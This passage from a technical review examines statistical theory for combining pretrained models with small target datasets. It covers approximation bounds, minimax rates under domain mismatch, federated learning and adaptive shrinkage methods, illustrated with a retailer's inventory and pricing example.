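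√(approximation error) ≤ C [S_head^(−2β/p_V) + p_K^(−(α − 1)) + S_emb^(−2β/p)].

S_head and S_emb are roughly width times depth for the two networks, and p is the number of parameters per product. The attention block turns each product's data into three vectors: a query and a key, both of length p_K, and a value, of length p_V. To estimate one product, it compares that product's query with every product's key and gives more weight to the values of products whose keys match more closely. The exponent β measures the smoothness of the functions the network has to approximate. The exponent α is larger when a few terms are enough to describe how relevant products are to each other.

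How much the output head must grow to improve accuracy depends heavily on p, the number of parameters per product, because the theorem requires p_V to be at least 2p + 1. With β = 1 and p = 1, p_V can be 3, and the head must be about 2.8 times as large to cut its contribution to the approximation error to a quarter. With p = 10, p_V is at least 21, and the same reduction requires a head about 1,400 times as large.

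These figures are only rates, because C depends on the unknown oracle rule. They can also be much too pessimistic. In the many-products example, the oracle rule is a straight line, which a tiny network can represent exactly. Under a single fixed prior, the best estimate for one product does not depend on the others, so a network needs no attention block to represent it.

A larger network also has more weights to finetune, which raises the bound on the generalisation error. Zhang and colleagues argue that pretraining eases this conflict, because simulated data are plentiful enough to train a large network and finetuning then changes only a small part of it. This is plausible, but it does not appear in Proposition 1, where better pretraining reduces only the domain gap.

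### From estimates to decisions

Retailers need order quantities and prices, not estimates for their own sake. Zhang and colleagues first estimate each product's parameter and then choose the decision that would be best if the estimate were exact. They define excess risk as the average loss compared with making decisions in the same way from the oracle's estimates. Their Theorem 4 bounds it, up to constants and logarithmic factors, by

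min{√r × N^(−q), domain gap} + N^(−q), where q = 4β/(p_V + 8β)

and r is the LoRA rank.

The exponent q comes from balancing two errors that depend on the size of the head, S. If LoRA adapts every layer, the number of finetuned parameters, k, grows in proportion to S, so the generalisation error is of order √(S/N). The approximation error is of order S^(−4β/p_V). With β = 1 and p_V = 3, the two balance when S grows as N^(3/11), which makes q equal to 4/11. With ten times as many products, the head size that balances the errors is 1.9 times as large, and the bound falls by a factor of 2.3. Theorem 2 also allows the smaller factor (k + 1)/N when k is below N. Using it would raise q to 4/7, so Theorem 4 does not make full use of Theorem 2.

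The required size of p_V is also unclear. The theorem requires at least 2p + 1, but the discussion after it gives 2τp + 1, where τ elsewhere denotes the number of products the network takes in together. With 500 products and β = 1, the second version would reduce q from 0.36 to 0.004, and the bound would hardly fall as the catalogue grew. The first version makes sense if the oracle rule considers one product at a time. Even then, the rate holds only if the network's Lipschitz constant stays bounded as the network grows.

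A more basic problem concerns the step from estimates to decisions. Zhang and colleagues assume that the best decision changes by at most L_x times the change in the parameter, and that its value changes by at most L_v times the change in the decision. If the finetuned model's estimate is T̂ and the oracle's is T*, the loss is therefore at most L_v L_x |T̂ − T*|. The average of |T̂ − T*| is at most the square root of the excess error, so these assumptions give

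excess risk ≤ L_v L_x √(excess error).

Theorem 4 uses the excess error itself instead of its square root. For an excess error of 0.0025, the square root is 0.05, which is twenty times as large.

Some problems have the better rate, for reasons beyond Lipschitz continuity. In Zhang and colleagues' pricing example, a product with market size θ and price x has expected demand θ − νx, where ν is its known price sensitivity. Expected revenue is θx − νx², and the best price is θ/(2ν). Revenue is flat near its peak, so small pricing errors reduce it very little. The average revenue lost by using T̂ instead of T* is the excess error divided by 4ν.

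The inventory example does not always work this way. A retailer pays b for each unit of unmet demand and h for each unsold unit. If the mean θ is known and the noise variance is 1, the best order is θ + z, where z is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability b/(b + h). If b is 9 and h is 1, z is 1.28. Using an estimate of θ in this formula treats the estimate as exact. In the many-products example, the true mean still has a variance of 0.5 after the retailer sees the sales figure. The best order is therefore 1.57 above the oracle's estimate, but the oracle orders only 1.28 above it.

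At that order, a small reduction in stock raises the average cost by about 0.48 per unit. If the pretrained centre is too low by 0.1, each order is too low by a further 0.05 and the average cost rises by about 0.026, roughly ten times the domain gap. If the centre is too low by 0.01, the extra cost is almost 100 times the gap. The ratio keeps growing as the error shrinks, so no constant multiple of the squared error can bound the loss. If the centre is slightly too high, costs are lower than with the oracle's estimates, because the extra stock makes up for the neglected uncertainty.

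In their simulations, Zhang and colleagues set both costs to 2. In the many-products example, equal costs make the oracle's order the best one, and for small errors the extra cost is about 0.65 times the excess error. The rate in Theorem 4 is reasonable in that example, but the stated assumptions do not support it in general. With the square root, q is half as large, so for β = 1 and p_V = 3, halving the bound on excess risk would take about 45 times as many products instead of about seven times.

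## What any method can achieve with a mismatched source and a small target sample

Proposition 1 is about one way of using a pretrained network, and it fails for that method when the sample is small. Another method might do better, perhaps much better than either the pretrained model or the target data alone. Statisticians study this question using the minimax risk. They decide which situations to allow for and find each estimator's largest expected squared error over those situations. The minimax risk is the smallest of these worst-case errors over all possible estimators, including those not yet invented. For one product with n sales figures and no other information, it is σ²/n, and the average of those figures achieves it. A related source can lower the minimax risk by ruling out some situations.

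Exact minimax risks are hard to calculate, so most results give only a rate, a formula that is correct up to a constant factor. A method is rate-optimal if its worst-case error stays within a constant multiple of the minimax risk. That constant may be 2 or 20, so one rate-optimal method can be much more accurate than another.

### The rate for a single source

Suppose a retailer wants to estimate d parameters for a new product, such as its mean weekly sales in d regions, and has n₀ weeks of sales. The retailer also has n₁ weeks of sales of last year's version. The two versions may have different parameters, but the distance between the two lists (the square root of the summed squared differences) is at most h. Each weekly figure has noise of variance τ², so τ here describes noise and not the spread of a prior. Chakraborty and Maity (2026), in *The Statistical Cost of Adaptation in Multi-Source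 Transfer Learning*, prove that the minimax risk then has the rate

dτ²/(n₀ + n₁) + min(h², dτ²/n₀).

A retailer who knows h can achieve the rate to within a factor of two by choosing between two simple estimators. The average of the target data alone has an error of dτ²/n₀. The average of all the data has a variance of dτ²/(n₀ + n₁) and a squared bias of at most h². The retailer uses whichever has the smaller error bound.

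Suppose there is one region, with τ = 10, h = 2 and 400 weeks of sales of the old version. With four weeks of sales of the new version, pooling guarantees an error of at most 4.25, while the target average has an error of 25. With 100 weeks, the error of the target average falls to 1, while the upper bound for pooling is still about 4.2.

Simulated data are practically unlimited, so dτ²/(n₀ + n₁) disappears and the rate becomes min(h², dτ²/n₀), the smaller of the error from the mismatch and the error from a small sample. In the many-products example, where the unknown parameter is the catalogue's centre, the excess error has the rate min(h²/4, 0.5/N). The first term is the domain gap at the largest possible miss, and the second is the excess error of full finetuning. A better-of-two guarantee is therefore achievable here, although fully minimising the sample loss does not provide it.

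*Minimax Rates and Adaptivity in Combining Experimental and Observational Data* (2021) had already given a one-parameter version for combining an experiment with observational data of limited bias. Chakraborty and Maity extend the result to d parameters and several sources. Their upper bound also covers regression coefficients and other estimates whose errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's.

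### Two cases that the data cannot tell apart

To show that no method can do better, we need only find two cases that produce similar data but require different estimates. Suppose there is one parameter and so much source data that we know the source's mean is 0. The target's mean is a in one case and −a in the other, where a is at most h. The source data are the same in both cases, so only the target data can distinguish them.

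The target average has a standard error of τ/√n₀. Let a be the smaller of h and this standard error. The two possible means are then at most two standard errors apart, and even the best test picks the wrong one at least 16% of the time. An estimate on the wrong side of zero misses the truth by at least a. Averaged over the two cases, the squared error is therefore at least 0.16a², and the error in the worse case cannot be below the average. This gives

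worst-case error ≥ 0.16 × min(h², τ²/n₀).

With d parameters and independent noise, the same argument applies to each parameter, with a squared mismatch of up to h²/d. Summing the d errors gives 0.16 × min(h², dτ²/n₀).

The other part of the rate, dτ²/(n₀ + n₁), comes from a pair of cases without mismatch. *Minimax Rates and Adaptivity in Combining Experimental and Observational Data* sets both parameters to δ in one case and to −δ in the other. If δ is no larger than the standard error of the pooled average, we often cannot tell which case is true, even with all the data.

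So no method can guarantee an error below about a sixth of the better of the two. This limit applies when h is the only thing known about the mismatch. With a single source, not knowing h multiplies the error by at most a logarithmic factor, according to Chakraborty and Maity.

### One shared model or many separate ones

In federated learning, clients such as phones or hospitals train a model together without sharing their data. Each client can use the shared model or train one on its own data alone. The retailer's problem arises for every client, with that client as the target and the other clients as its source.

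Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *A Theorem of the Alternative for Personalized Federated Learning*, measure how much the clients differ. Let m clients hold N observations in total, so that N now counts observations and not products. Client i has n_i observations, and its best parameters are w_i. The heterogeneity is

R² = (1/N) × Σ n_i ‖w_i − w̄‖²,

where w̄ is the average of the w_i, weighted by sample size. R² is zero if one model is best for everyone.

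The shared model comes from federated averaging, in which clients update a common model on their own data and a server averages the updates. Its error is at most of order 1/N + R². Separate training has an error of order m/N, however different the clients are. If the clients have similar sample sizes, no method can guarantee an error of smaller order than

1/N + min(R², m/N).

The single shared model is therefore rate-optimal when R² is below a threshold of order m/N, and separate training is rate-optimal above it. Since m/N is one over the number of observations per client, the choice depends on how large the differences between clients are relative to the noise in a single client's estimate.

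With 100 clients and 50 observations each, the threshold is 0.02, ignoring constants. If R² is 0.001, the shared model has an error of about 0.0012, compared with 0.02 for separate training. If R² is 0.1, the shared model's error is about five times that of separate training. The theorem requires smooth loss functions that curve upwards at least as fast as some parabola, and many standard regression models meet this condition.

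For prediction tasks, Chen and colleagues suggest training both separate models and a shared model, then keeping whichever has the lower test error. They also warn that constants matter in practice and that a more sophisticated method may do better than both. The many-products example illustrates this. If each product is a client with one sales figure, separate training gives the raw figure and the shared model gives the catalogue mean. The variance of the true means equals the noise variance, so this catalogue is at the threshold. Both estimates are therefore rate-optimal, but their midpoint has half the error of either.

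FedProx, a well-known federated algorithm, is designed to find such a compromise by penalising the distance between each client's model and the shared one. For moderate heterogeneity, Chen and colleagues could only prove a bound for FedProx that is worse than the bound for the better of the two simple methods. They suspect this is due to a weakness in their proof rather than in the algorithm.

### The best blend of two estimates

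For the retailer's catalogue, the gain from a compromise has an exact formula. Finetuning that stops at the best point, a fraction s = δ²/(δ² + 2/N) of the way to the sample average, has an excess error of

(1/4) × δ²(2/N)/(δ² + 2/N).

If A is the domain gap, δ²/4, and B is the excess error of full finetuning, 0.5/N, the formula becomes AB/(A + B). Since A + B is between one and two times the larger error, the blend's error is between half and all of the smaller error.

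| Products (δ = 0.5) | Domain gap | Full finetuning | Best blend | Blend as a share of the smaller error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 80% |
| 8 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.031 | 50% |
| 32 | 0.0625 | 0.0156 | 0.0125 | 80% |
| 200 | 0.0625 | 0.0025 | 0.0024 | 96% |

Blending the retailer's two estimates helps most at the crossover, where they are about equally accurate. Far from the crossover, one estimate is so much better that the other adds little.

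A retailer who does not know δ but is sure that it is at most h can use h in the formula for s. The excess error is then at most the value of the blend formula with h in place of δ, and it is lower if δ is less than h. With a single mismatched parameter, the minimum is a fair guide to what is possible, because even the ideal blend can at best halve it.

### Ten parameters, one of them wrong

Larger gains are possible when the prior is wrong for only some of several parameters. Suppose there are ten parameters, and estimating each from the target data gives a variance of 1. The prior is exactly right for nine of them and off by 5 for the tenth.

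| Squared error | Nine parameters the prior has right | The parameter it has wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior alone | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Data alone | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Best blend with one weight for all ten | 4.6 | 2.6 | 7.1 |
| Better source for each parameter | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Choosing separately for each parameter whether to use the prior reduces the error to a tenth of the smaller of the two totals. That smaller total comes from accepting or rejecting the whole prior, even though the prior is exactly right for nine-tenths of the parameters.

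This does not contradict the minimax rate, which has to cover every mismatch of total size h. With h = 5, the prior could also be off by about 1.6 on each of the ten parameters. The data would then be better than the prior for every parameter, so choosing between them separately would give the same total error of 10 as using the data alone.

The retailer also has to find out which parameter is wrong. One simple rule keeps the prior's value unless the data differ from it by more than three standard errors. Its total error in this example is 1.7, so the retailer keeps most of the gain without knowing in advance where the mistake is. But if the prior were off by 3 instead of 5, the rule would miss the mistake half the time, and its total error would be 5.3.

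Theories of sparse regression, where only s of d possible inputs matter, show the same effect. They limit the sum of the absolute differences between source and target coefficients to h. A mismatch of that size can be large in a few coefficients or tiny in many, but not large in many. With r = (log d)/n₀ and plentiful source data, the rate that Chakraborty and Maity quote from earlier work is

min(h², h√r, sr).

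Here h² is the error from relying on the source, and sr is the error from using only target data. A bound based on the better of these two options would lack the middle term. If s = 100 and h = 10√r, the outer terms both equal 100r but the middle one is only 10r, so combining the data reduces the error tenfold. *Joint-Sparse Transfer Learning for High-Dimensional Multi-Output Regression* (2026) proves a similar lower bound for models that predict several outcomes at once. As the mismatch grows, the unavoidable error rises in proportion to h until it reaches the target-only rate, beyond which no use of the source data can improve the rate.

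### Weak and strong transfer

Hanneke and Kpotufe (2026), in *Help Me Help You*, study more generally when a learner can do better with two datasets than with the better one alone. Let e_S be the source excess error that a learner can achieve with the source data, and e_T the target excess error that it can achieve with the target data. Their weak modulus, W(e), is the largest target excess error among all available rules whose source excess error is at most e. It also covers the transfer exponent from their earlier work. A learner who uses only source data can therefore guarantee a target excess error of at most W(e_S).

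If W is all that anyone knows about how source and target relate, the best possible guarantee has the rate min{e_T, W(e_S)}. Hanneke and Kpotufe call this weak transfer. For linear regression with d inputs and noise variance σ², their lower bound is a constant times

min{dσ²/n₀, λdσ²/n₁ + g}.

The number g is an upper bound on the excess error that the best rule for the source has on the target, so it corresponds to the domain gap. The factor λ is an upper bound on how much more the inputs vary in the target than in the source, in any direction. With unlimited source data, the remaining error is the smaller of g and the error from using target data alone.

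In strong transfer, the two datasets rule out different mistakes. Suppose discounts and advertising always occurred together in an old market, so a rule based on either predicted sales equally well. In a new market they vary independently, and only discounts affect sales. Each candidate rule multiplies one of the two inputs by a coefficient c, and the correct rule multiplies discounts by 1. Both inputs and the noise have variance 1. This example adapts one by Hanneke and Kpotufe to retail.

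| Excess error | Old market (source) | New market (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Rule based on discounts | (1 − c)² | (1 − c)² |
| Rule based on advertising | (1 − c)² | 1 + c² |

No amount of source data can show which input to use, and using the wrong one adds about 2 to the excess error. With 40 target observations alone, the estimate of c is noisy and the excess error is about 0.03. Adding 10,000 source observations makes the estimate of c very precise. The target data are then needed only to select between two rules, and the selection is wrong for about one target sample in 30,000. The total excess error is below 0.0002, less than a hundredth of the error with the target data alone.

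Hanneke and Kpotufe prove that strong transfer cannot occur if the loss is convex and every average of two available rules is also available. Linear regression with squared error meets both conditions. If one rule is good on the source but bad on the target, and another is good on both, then all their averages are good on the source. One of these averages has a target error at the limit of what the target data can detect, so neither dataset rules it out. This argument does not apply to the discount example, because an average of its two kinds of rule would use both inputs, which no available rule does.

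The ten-parameter example meets both conditions, so by this definition it is weak transfer, yet choosing parameter by parameter reduced the error tenfold. This was possible because most of the mismatch was in one parameter and the retailer could check each parameter separately. W does not capture this structure because it depends only on total errors, and a guarantee based on totals has to allow for a mismatch in any direction, including one spread over all ten parameters.

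For strong transfer, Hanneke and Kpotufe construct a procedure that needs no prior knowledge of how source and target relate. It collects the rules that fit the target data nearly as well as the best one, does the same for the source, and returns a rule that is in both collections. If there is none, it applies a stricter standard of fit to the target and, among the rules that meet it, returns the one that fits the source best. Finetuning works in the opposite order, searching for a good target rule among those that fit the source. In their analysis, finetuning achieves the better-of-two rate when one rule is best for both source and target, but it can do harm if every rule that suits the source is bad for the target.

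### Datasets that cover different ground

Source and target data can also complement each other when the correct rule is the same for both but the inputs differ. For a large class of linear regression problems of this kind, Wu and colleagues found that about N² source observations are as good as N target observations. Replacing 1,000 target observations could therefore take a million source observations. The source inputs must also vary enough in the directions that matter most for the target.

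A small amount of target data can greatly reduce this requirement. In one of their examples, the correct rule has two non-zero coefficients. The input for the first varies a lot in the target but hardly at all in the source, so learning its coefficient from source data takes extremely long. The input for the second varies a lot in the source but only weakly in the target, where many irrelevant inputs vary just as weakly and add noise to the estimates. Pretraining quickly learns the second coefficient, and finetuning with small steps then learns the first without fitting much noise in the weak inputs.

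| Observations needed for an excess error of 0.0001, ignoring constants and logarithms | Target | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Target data only | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Source data only | 0 | 100,000,000 |
| Pretraining and finetuning | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Including the logarithms raises the numbers in the last row to about 850,000 target and 92,000 source observations. At this accuracy, the guaranteed saving is therefore mostly in source data, and the saving in target data becomes large only at much smaller errors.

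Wu and colleagues compared versions of a single training algorithm, so their example does not show what other methods could do. Shabanzadeh, Wu and Mondelli (2026), in *Minimax-optimal Scaling Laws in Ridge Regression via Transfer Learning*, compare pretraining and finetuning with the minimax rate, which is the best worst-case rate any method can achieve. In their model, the variance of the k-th input is k^(−a) in the source and k^(−b) in the target, and both tasks have the same coefficients. The target has n observations and the source has about n^γ. Using both datasets gives a faster rate than using either alone only if b − a is above 1 and γ lies between a threshold and 1.

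In their simulations, a is 2, b is 6 and the threshold is about 0.51. With γ = 0.8, the error falls as n^(−0.88) with target data only, n^(−0.80) with source data only and n^(−0.95) with both. For a million target and 63,000 source observations, using both would reduce the error by a factor of about 2.7 compared with using the better of the two alone, ignoring constants. The source sample here is smaller than the target sample, whereas in pretraining it is usually larger. When b − a is above 1 and the source sample is at least as large as the target sample, source data alone achieve the same rate as both.

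Within this favourable range, the two-stage method's error falls as fast as that of methods that use both datasets at once. Shabanzadeh and colleagues prove this for finetuning in a single pass through the target data. For finetuning with a penalty on the distance from the pretrained coefficients, they prove it for a close approximation to the error. The best pretraining settings do not depend on the target, so one pretrained model can be used for many targets. Shabanzadeh and colleagues also trained the language model GPT-2 small on web text and finetuned it on Python code. When the source data grew along with the target data, the loss could fall faster than with either dataset alone, but this advantage shrank when finetuning made several passes.

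For curves of unknown shape, a 2022 result by Pathak and colleagues suggested that combining source and target data could not improve the rate. In *On a synergistic learning phenomenon in nonparametric domain adaptation*, Zhou and Yang (2025) attribute this to that result taking the worst case over many pairs of input distributions. They fix one pair and find that combining the data can improve the rate.

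Suppose a retailer wants to learn how demand depends on price, which is scaled to run from 0 to 1. Target prices are spread evenly, while source prices have density 4x³, so low prices are rare. Only about 100 of a million source observations have a price below 0.1. The retailer also has about 32,000 target observations, of which about 3,200 are below 0.1. For a demand curve without abrupt jumps, either dataset alone gives an error of about 0.001, ignoring constants, and both together give about 0.0003. The combined estimate is more accurate because it draws on the denser dataset at each price, which is the target data below about 0.2 and the source data above that.

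The gain depends on the sample sizes. With fewer than about 1,000 target observations, too few are at low prices to improve the rate, and with a million or more, the source data no longer improve it. If low prices were less rare in the source, for example with a density of 2x, using the better dataset alone would achieve the best rate at every sample size.

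## Choosing when the size of the mismatch is unknown

A retailer's choice between the pretrained model, the target data and a blend should depend on the size of the mismatch, which the retailer usually has to judge from the same small sample. Statisticians call a procedure adaptive if it does nearly as well as one that is given the size of the mismatch in advance. This is hard for any procedure to achieve when the mismatch is about as large as the noise in the target data, because a mismatch of that size is hard to detect but large enough to matter.

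The procedures can be compared in a simple setting where the target data give an unbiased estimate x of some quantity, with variance 1, and the pretrained value differs from the true value by δ. The expected squared error is 1 when using the data alone and δ² when using the pretrained value alone. The same setting applies to choosing a centre in the many-products example, where one unit of distance is √(2/N) and one unit of error is an excess error of 0.5/N. With 200 products, δ = 2 means the pretrained centre is off by 0.2.

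### Testing the pretrained value

The retailer can keep the pretrained value unless x differs from it by more than 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance. If the pretrained value is exactly right, this test rejects it only 5% of the time, but those are the times when x is furthest from the truth, so the average squared error is 0.28. If the pretrained value is off by 2, the retailer still keeps it 48% of the time, with a squared error of 4 each time. The average squared error is 2.44, more than twice that of using the data alone.

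A threshold of 1 reduces the worst error from about 2.46 to 1.26. However, when the pretrained value is exact, the error rises to 0.80, so the retailer loses most of the benefit of pretraining.

*Adapting to Misspecification* (Armstrong, Kline and Sun, 2023) illustrates this with economists' earlier estimates of how much an additional newspaper raises voter turnout in US presidential elections. A precise method that may be biased gave 0.26 percentage points (standard error 0.09), and a safer method gave 0.43 (standard error 0.14). The two estimates differ by about 1.6 standard errors of their difference, so a researcher using a conventional test would keep 0.26 and ignore the other estimate. If the difference had been slightly larger, the researcher would have used only the safer estimate.

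Armstrong and colleagues compare such rules with an oracle that is given the size of the bias. In this example, the test's mean squared error can be 118% above the oracle's. The test performs worst when the bias is about as large as its threshold.

### Comparing models on held-out data

Machine-learning developers more often set aside part of the target data and choose the model that does better on it. The retailer can do this by computing the finetuning loss on held-out products, which doesn't require knowing any true means. In the many-products example, this means choosing whichever centre is closer to the average of the held-out sales figures.

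If the retailer uses half the products for finetuning and holds out half for the comparison, the finetuned centre has a variance of 2 instead of 1. The held-out average is just as noisy, so the retailer often chooses the worse model. When the pretrained value is off by 4, the retailer still keeps it about one time in ten, and the average error is 3.35. Refitting the chosen model on all the products reduces that error to about 2.5. But when the pretrained value is exact, refitting raises the average error from 0.45 to 0.61.

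This price matters less when a single choice settles many parameters. Chakraborty and Maity analyse a retailer's problem of this kind, with d parameters, n₀ target observations and noise variance τ². Choosing among M candidates on held-out data adds an error of order

τ² × min(log M, d)/n₀

to the error of the best candidate. With one parameter, this is about as large as the whole error of using the target data alone. With 1,000 parameters and two candidates, it is less than a thousandth of that error.

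The comparison can also favour the source. In *Limits of Model Selection under Transfer Learning*, Hanneke, Kpotufe and Mahdaviyeh (2023) keep the source-trained classifier unless it does clearly worse than the target-trained one on held-out target data. The margin they allow depends on how often the two classifiers disagree. If the classifiers disagree on only 1% of inputs, the other 99% add no noise to the comparison, so even a small difference in error is informative. For a fixed class of models, this kind of rule achieves the better-of-two rate and does not require knowledge of how source and target are related.

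### Stopping early and penalising distance

The retailer can avoid an all-or-nothing choice by stopping finetuning early. An alternative is to let finetuning run to the end but penalise the distance from the pretrained model. For one parameter with pretrained value m, minimising

(x − t)² + λ(t − m)²

moves the estimate t a fraction s = 1/(1 + λ) of the way from m to x. Early stopping gives the same set of estimates, so the two methods have the same weakness: the best s depends on δ. Stopping halfway has an error of 0.25 if the pretrained value is exact and 4.25 if it is off by 4.

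A reliable upper limit on the mismatch solves this problem. In *A Class of Geometric Structures in Transfer Learning*, Zhang, Blanchet and colleagues (2022) prove that, given such a limit, a suitable blend has a smaller worst-case error in linear regression than any method that uses only target data. If the retailer knows that δ is at most 1, stopping halfway guarantees an error of at most 0.5. The guarantee no longer holds if the limit is wrong.

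With many parameters, early stopping moves the model further toward the sample's solution in some directions than in others. In the very wide networks that Sun and Raskutti study, finetuning behaves almost like linear regression and learns some directions much faster than others. Each direction's eigenvalue measures its speed. Suppose the step size is 0.1 and two directions have eigenvalues of 1 and 0.01. After 50 steps, finetuning has moved more than 99% of the way to the sample's solution in the fast direction, but only 5% in the slow one. Stopping then mostly keeps the pretrained model in the slow directions, where the target data carry little information.

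Sun and Raskutti's stopping rule depends on these eigenvalues. It also stops training sooner when there is more noise and later when the pretrained and target functions are further apart. The retailer doesn't know how far apart they are, and Sun and Raskutti note that developers typically use a held-out set to decide when to stop. In a small sample, this again takes scarce data away from finetuning. Their theory also assumes that the linear approximation can represent the whole difference between the pretrained and target functions.

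### Abandoning the prior gradually

A test does badly partly because it jumps from one estimate to another. Soft thresholding removes the jump by keeping the pretrained value if x is within λ standard errors of it, and otherwise moving x towards it by λ standard errors. With λ = 1, the error never exceeds 2, however wrong the pretrained value is.

In the newspaper example, Armstrong and colleagues calculate that the best threshold is 0.64, which gives an estimate of 0.36. Its error is never more than 46% above the oracle's. Their optimal adaptive estimator, which has no simple formula, only lowers this to 44%. Both have about 40% less error than the safer estimate if there is no bias, and 29% to 39% more if the bias is very large.

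A robust mixture prior has a similar effect. The retailer gives some weight to the informative prior and the rest to a vague one, and Bayes' theorem updates these weights when data arrive. Suppose the retailer puts half the weight on the pretrained value being exact and half on a normal distribution around it with variance 24. The estimate is then

0.96 × p × (distance of x from the pretrained value),

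measured from the pretrained value, where p is the updated weight of the vague prior. If x is 1 away, p falls to 0.24, because the exact prior predicted such a small difference better. At a distance of 2, p is 0.58, and at a distance of 4 it is 0.998, so the estimate is close to x.

| Average squared error | δ = 0 | δ = 1 | δ = 2 | δ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better of pretrained value and data | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
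| Test at 1.96 | 0.28 | 1.26 | 2.44 | 1.21 |
| Held-out comparison, half the data | 0.45 | 1.05 | 2.20 | 3.35 |
| Stopping halfway | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 4.25 |
| Soft thresholding, λ = 1 | 0.15 | 0.72 | 1.59 | 2.00 |
| Robust mixture prior | 0.23 | 0.78 | 1.64 | 1.29 |

Every procedure in the table does better than the data alone when the pretrained value is exact and worse when it is off by 2. Some loss of this kind is unavoidable when estimating a single mean. The mixture prior does better than the test at δ = 0, 1 and 2, and only slightly worse at δ = 4.

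The mixture's performance depends on choices the retailer makes before seeing the data. The less obvious one is the width of the vague prior. Increasing its variance from 24 to 2,500 makes the informative prior harder to abandon, even though a wider prior looks more cautious. A very wide prior spreads its probability over so many values that it gives little to any particular one. When x is 3 standard errors away, the vague prior's weight is only 0.64 with a variance of 2,500, compared with 0.94 with a variance of 24.

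### Three or more parameters

With several parameters, the retailer can improve on the data without any limit on the mismatch. The method is a version of James–Stein shrinkage, which Green and Strawderman proposed in 1991 for combining an unbiased estimate with a possibly biased one. Let x now be a list of d unbiased estimates, each with variance 1 and independent noise, and let m be the list of pretrained values. The combined estimate is

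T = x − (d − 2)(x − m)/‖x − m‖².

It moves x towards m by a larger fraction when the two are close together. The observed distance determines the fraction, so the retailer doesn't need to know the size of the mismatch.

Stein's identity, which also gives the finetuning loss, shows why this works. The move towards m changes the total squared error in two ways. It adds (d − 2)²/‖x − m‖² for its own length, and it subtracts twice the covariance between the move and the noise in x. By Stein's identity, that covariance averages (d − 2)² × E[1/‖x − m‖²]. The total error is therefore

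d − (d − 2)² × E[1/‖x − m‖²].

This error is below d, the error from using the data alone, whenever d is at least 3. That holds however wrong the pretrained values are, as long as they are independent of the noise in the target data. If they are exactly right, the error is 2 for every d of at least 3, so with ten parameters the retailer's error is 80% lower than with the data alone.

The guarantee covers only the total error. In the earlier example, where the prior is wrong by 5 on one of ten parameters, James–Stein shrinkage has a total error of about 8.0, compared with 10 for the data alone, but it more than doubles the error for that parameter. Testing each parameter separately was much more accurate there, with a total error of 1.7, because James–Stein shrinkage has to apply the same fraction to all ten.

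The condition on d excludes many simple problems. Armstrong and colleagues point out that Stein's argument does not apply to a single number, such as the effect of a newspaper. The same is true of a single catalogue centre. A finetuned network has enough parameters to meet the condition, but the method also needs an unbiased estimate of each one, and the retailer cannot get those for 6,000 parameters from 500 sales figures.

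### Adaptation cost with one source

Chakraborty and Maity measure how much worse a method performs because the mismatch is unknown. For each possible upper bound h on the mismatch, they divide the method's worst-case error by the oracle rate, which is the best rate achievable when h is known. The method's adaptation cost is the largest of these ratios. The intrinsic cost is the smallest adaptation cost that any method can have.

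With one source, the unavoidable increase in error from not knowing the size of the mismatch grows at most with the logarithm of the total sample size. Chakraborty and Maity prove this with a method that draws a confidence region around the target average and a smaller one around the average of all the data. The method uses all the data if the regions overlap and only the target data otherwise. If the mismatch is small enough to be harmless, the regions almost always overlap and the retailer benefits from pooling. If they overlap despite a larger mismatch, the pooled average is still close to the target average, so the error is not much larger than with the target data alone.

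A logarithmic penalty can still be large. Suppose the source has a million times as much data as the target. Without any mismatch, pooling has an error of about 0.000001, while the test at 1.96 has an error of 0.28, which is 280,000 times the oracle's. To get close to 0.000001, the retailer has to raise the threshold to about 5.5. The test then keeps pretrained values that are off by nearly 5, and its error can reach about 18.

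A weakness of this measure is that it counts an increase in error from 0.000001 to 0.0001 as a hundredfold loss, although hardly any retailer would notice it. A retailer who cares about absolute errors may prefer the lower threshold.

A similar positive result holds for classification. Reeve, Cannings and Samworth (2021), in *Adaptive transfer learning*, consider cases such as tax fraud, where a tax authority has simple screening results for most people but proper audits for only a few. They assume that, within broad groups of taxpayers, people who are more likely to be flagged by the screening are approximately those more likely to have committed fraud. The screening data can then be used to rank taxpayers by risk within each group, and the audits are needed only to find the groups and the right cut-off in each. This method achieves the best possible rate, apart from logarithmic factors,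 without requiring prior knowledge of how screening and fraud are related.

Adapting an estimate to an unknown mismatch is easier than adapting its confidence interval. *Minimax Rates and Adaptivity in Combining Experimental and Observational Data* proves that confidence intervals generally cannot adapt, even with one source. An interval has to cover the truth for every mismatch that the target data might fail to detect. Unless the retailer has strong reasons to believe the mismatch is small, a valid interval can be shorter than the one from the target data alone by at most a constant factor. The pretrained model may therefore give the retailer a much better demand forecast without justifying a much smaller safety stock.

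### Two sources can be harder than one

A retailer with two sources, for instance two simulations based on different managers' beliefs, also has to find out which is closer to the truth. Chakraborty and Maity prove that this changes the problem. If each source has n observations, the intrinsic cost is of order

n/(d n₀)

whenever this ratio exceeds 1. It therefore grows in proportion to the amount of source data.

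Their argument uses two cases with identical source data. In a simplified version, the two sources have means of −2 and 2, and the target's mean is −2 in the first case and 2 in the second. The retailer has 25 weeks of target data with a standard deviation of 10, so the target average has a standard error of 2. As in the lower bound for a single source, the target data are often not enough to distinguish the two cases, so no method can guarantee an error below 0.63.

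Someone who knew which source was right would pool it with the target data. With 10,000 observations per source, their error would be 0.01, whereas no adaptive method can guarantee an error below 0.63, more than 60 times as large. More source data would lower the 0.01 but not the 0.63, because an adaptive method can identify the right source only from the target data. Simulated data are practically unlimited, so if the two sources are competing simulations, the ratio of the two errors has no upper limit.

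Adaptation becomes easier with more parameters because the oracle's error grows with d, while choosing between the sources remains a single decision. With 1,000 parameters and the same sample sizes, n/(d n₀) is 0.4, and the penalty for not knowing the size of the mismatch is bounded by a constant. Adding sources makes the choice harder. If the target and all m sources have the same number of observations, the penalty is at least of order m/d.

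The retailer can always use the estimate from the target data alone, so it doesn't have to do worse than that, even when not knowing the size of the mismatch adds a lot of error. But it can't count on getting the full benefit of a good source when it might mistake a bad source for a good one.

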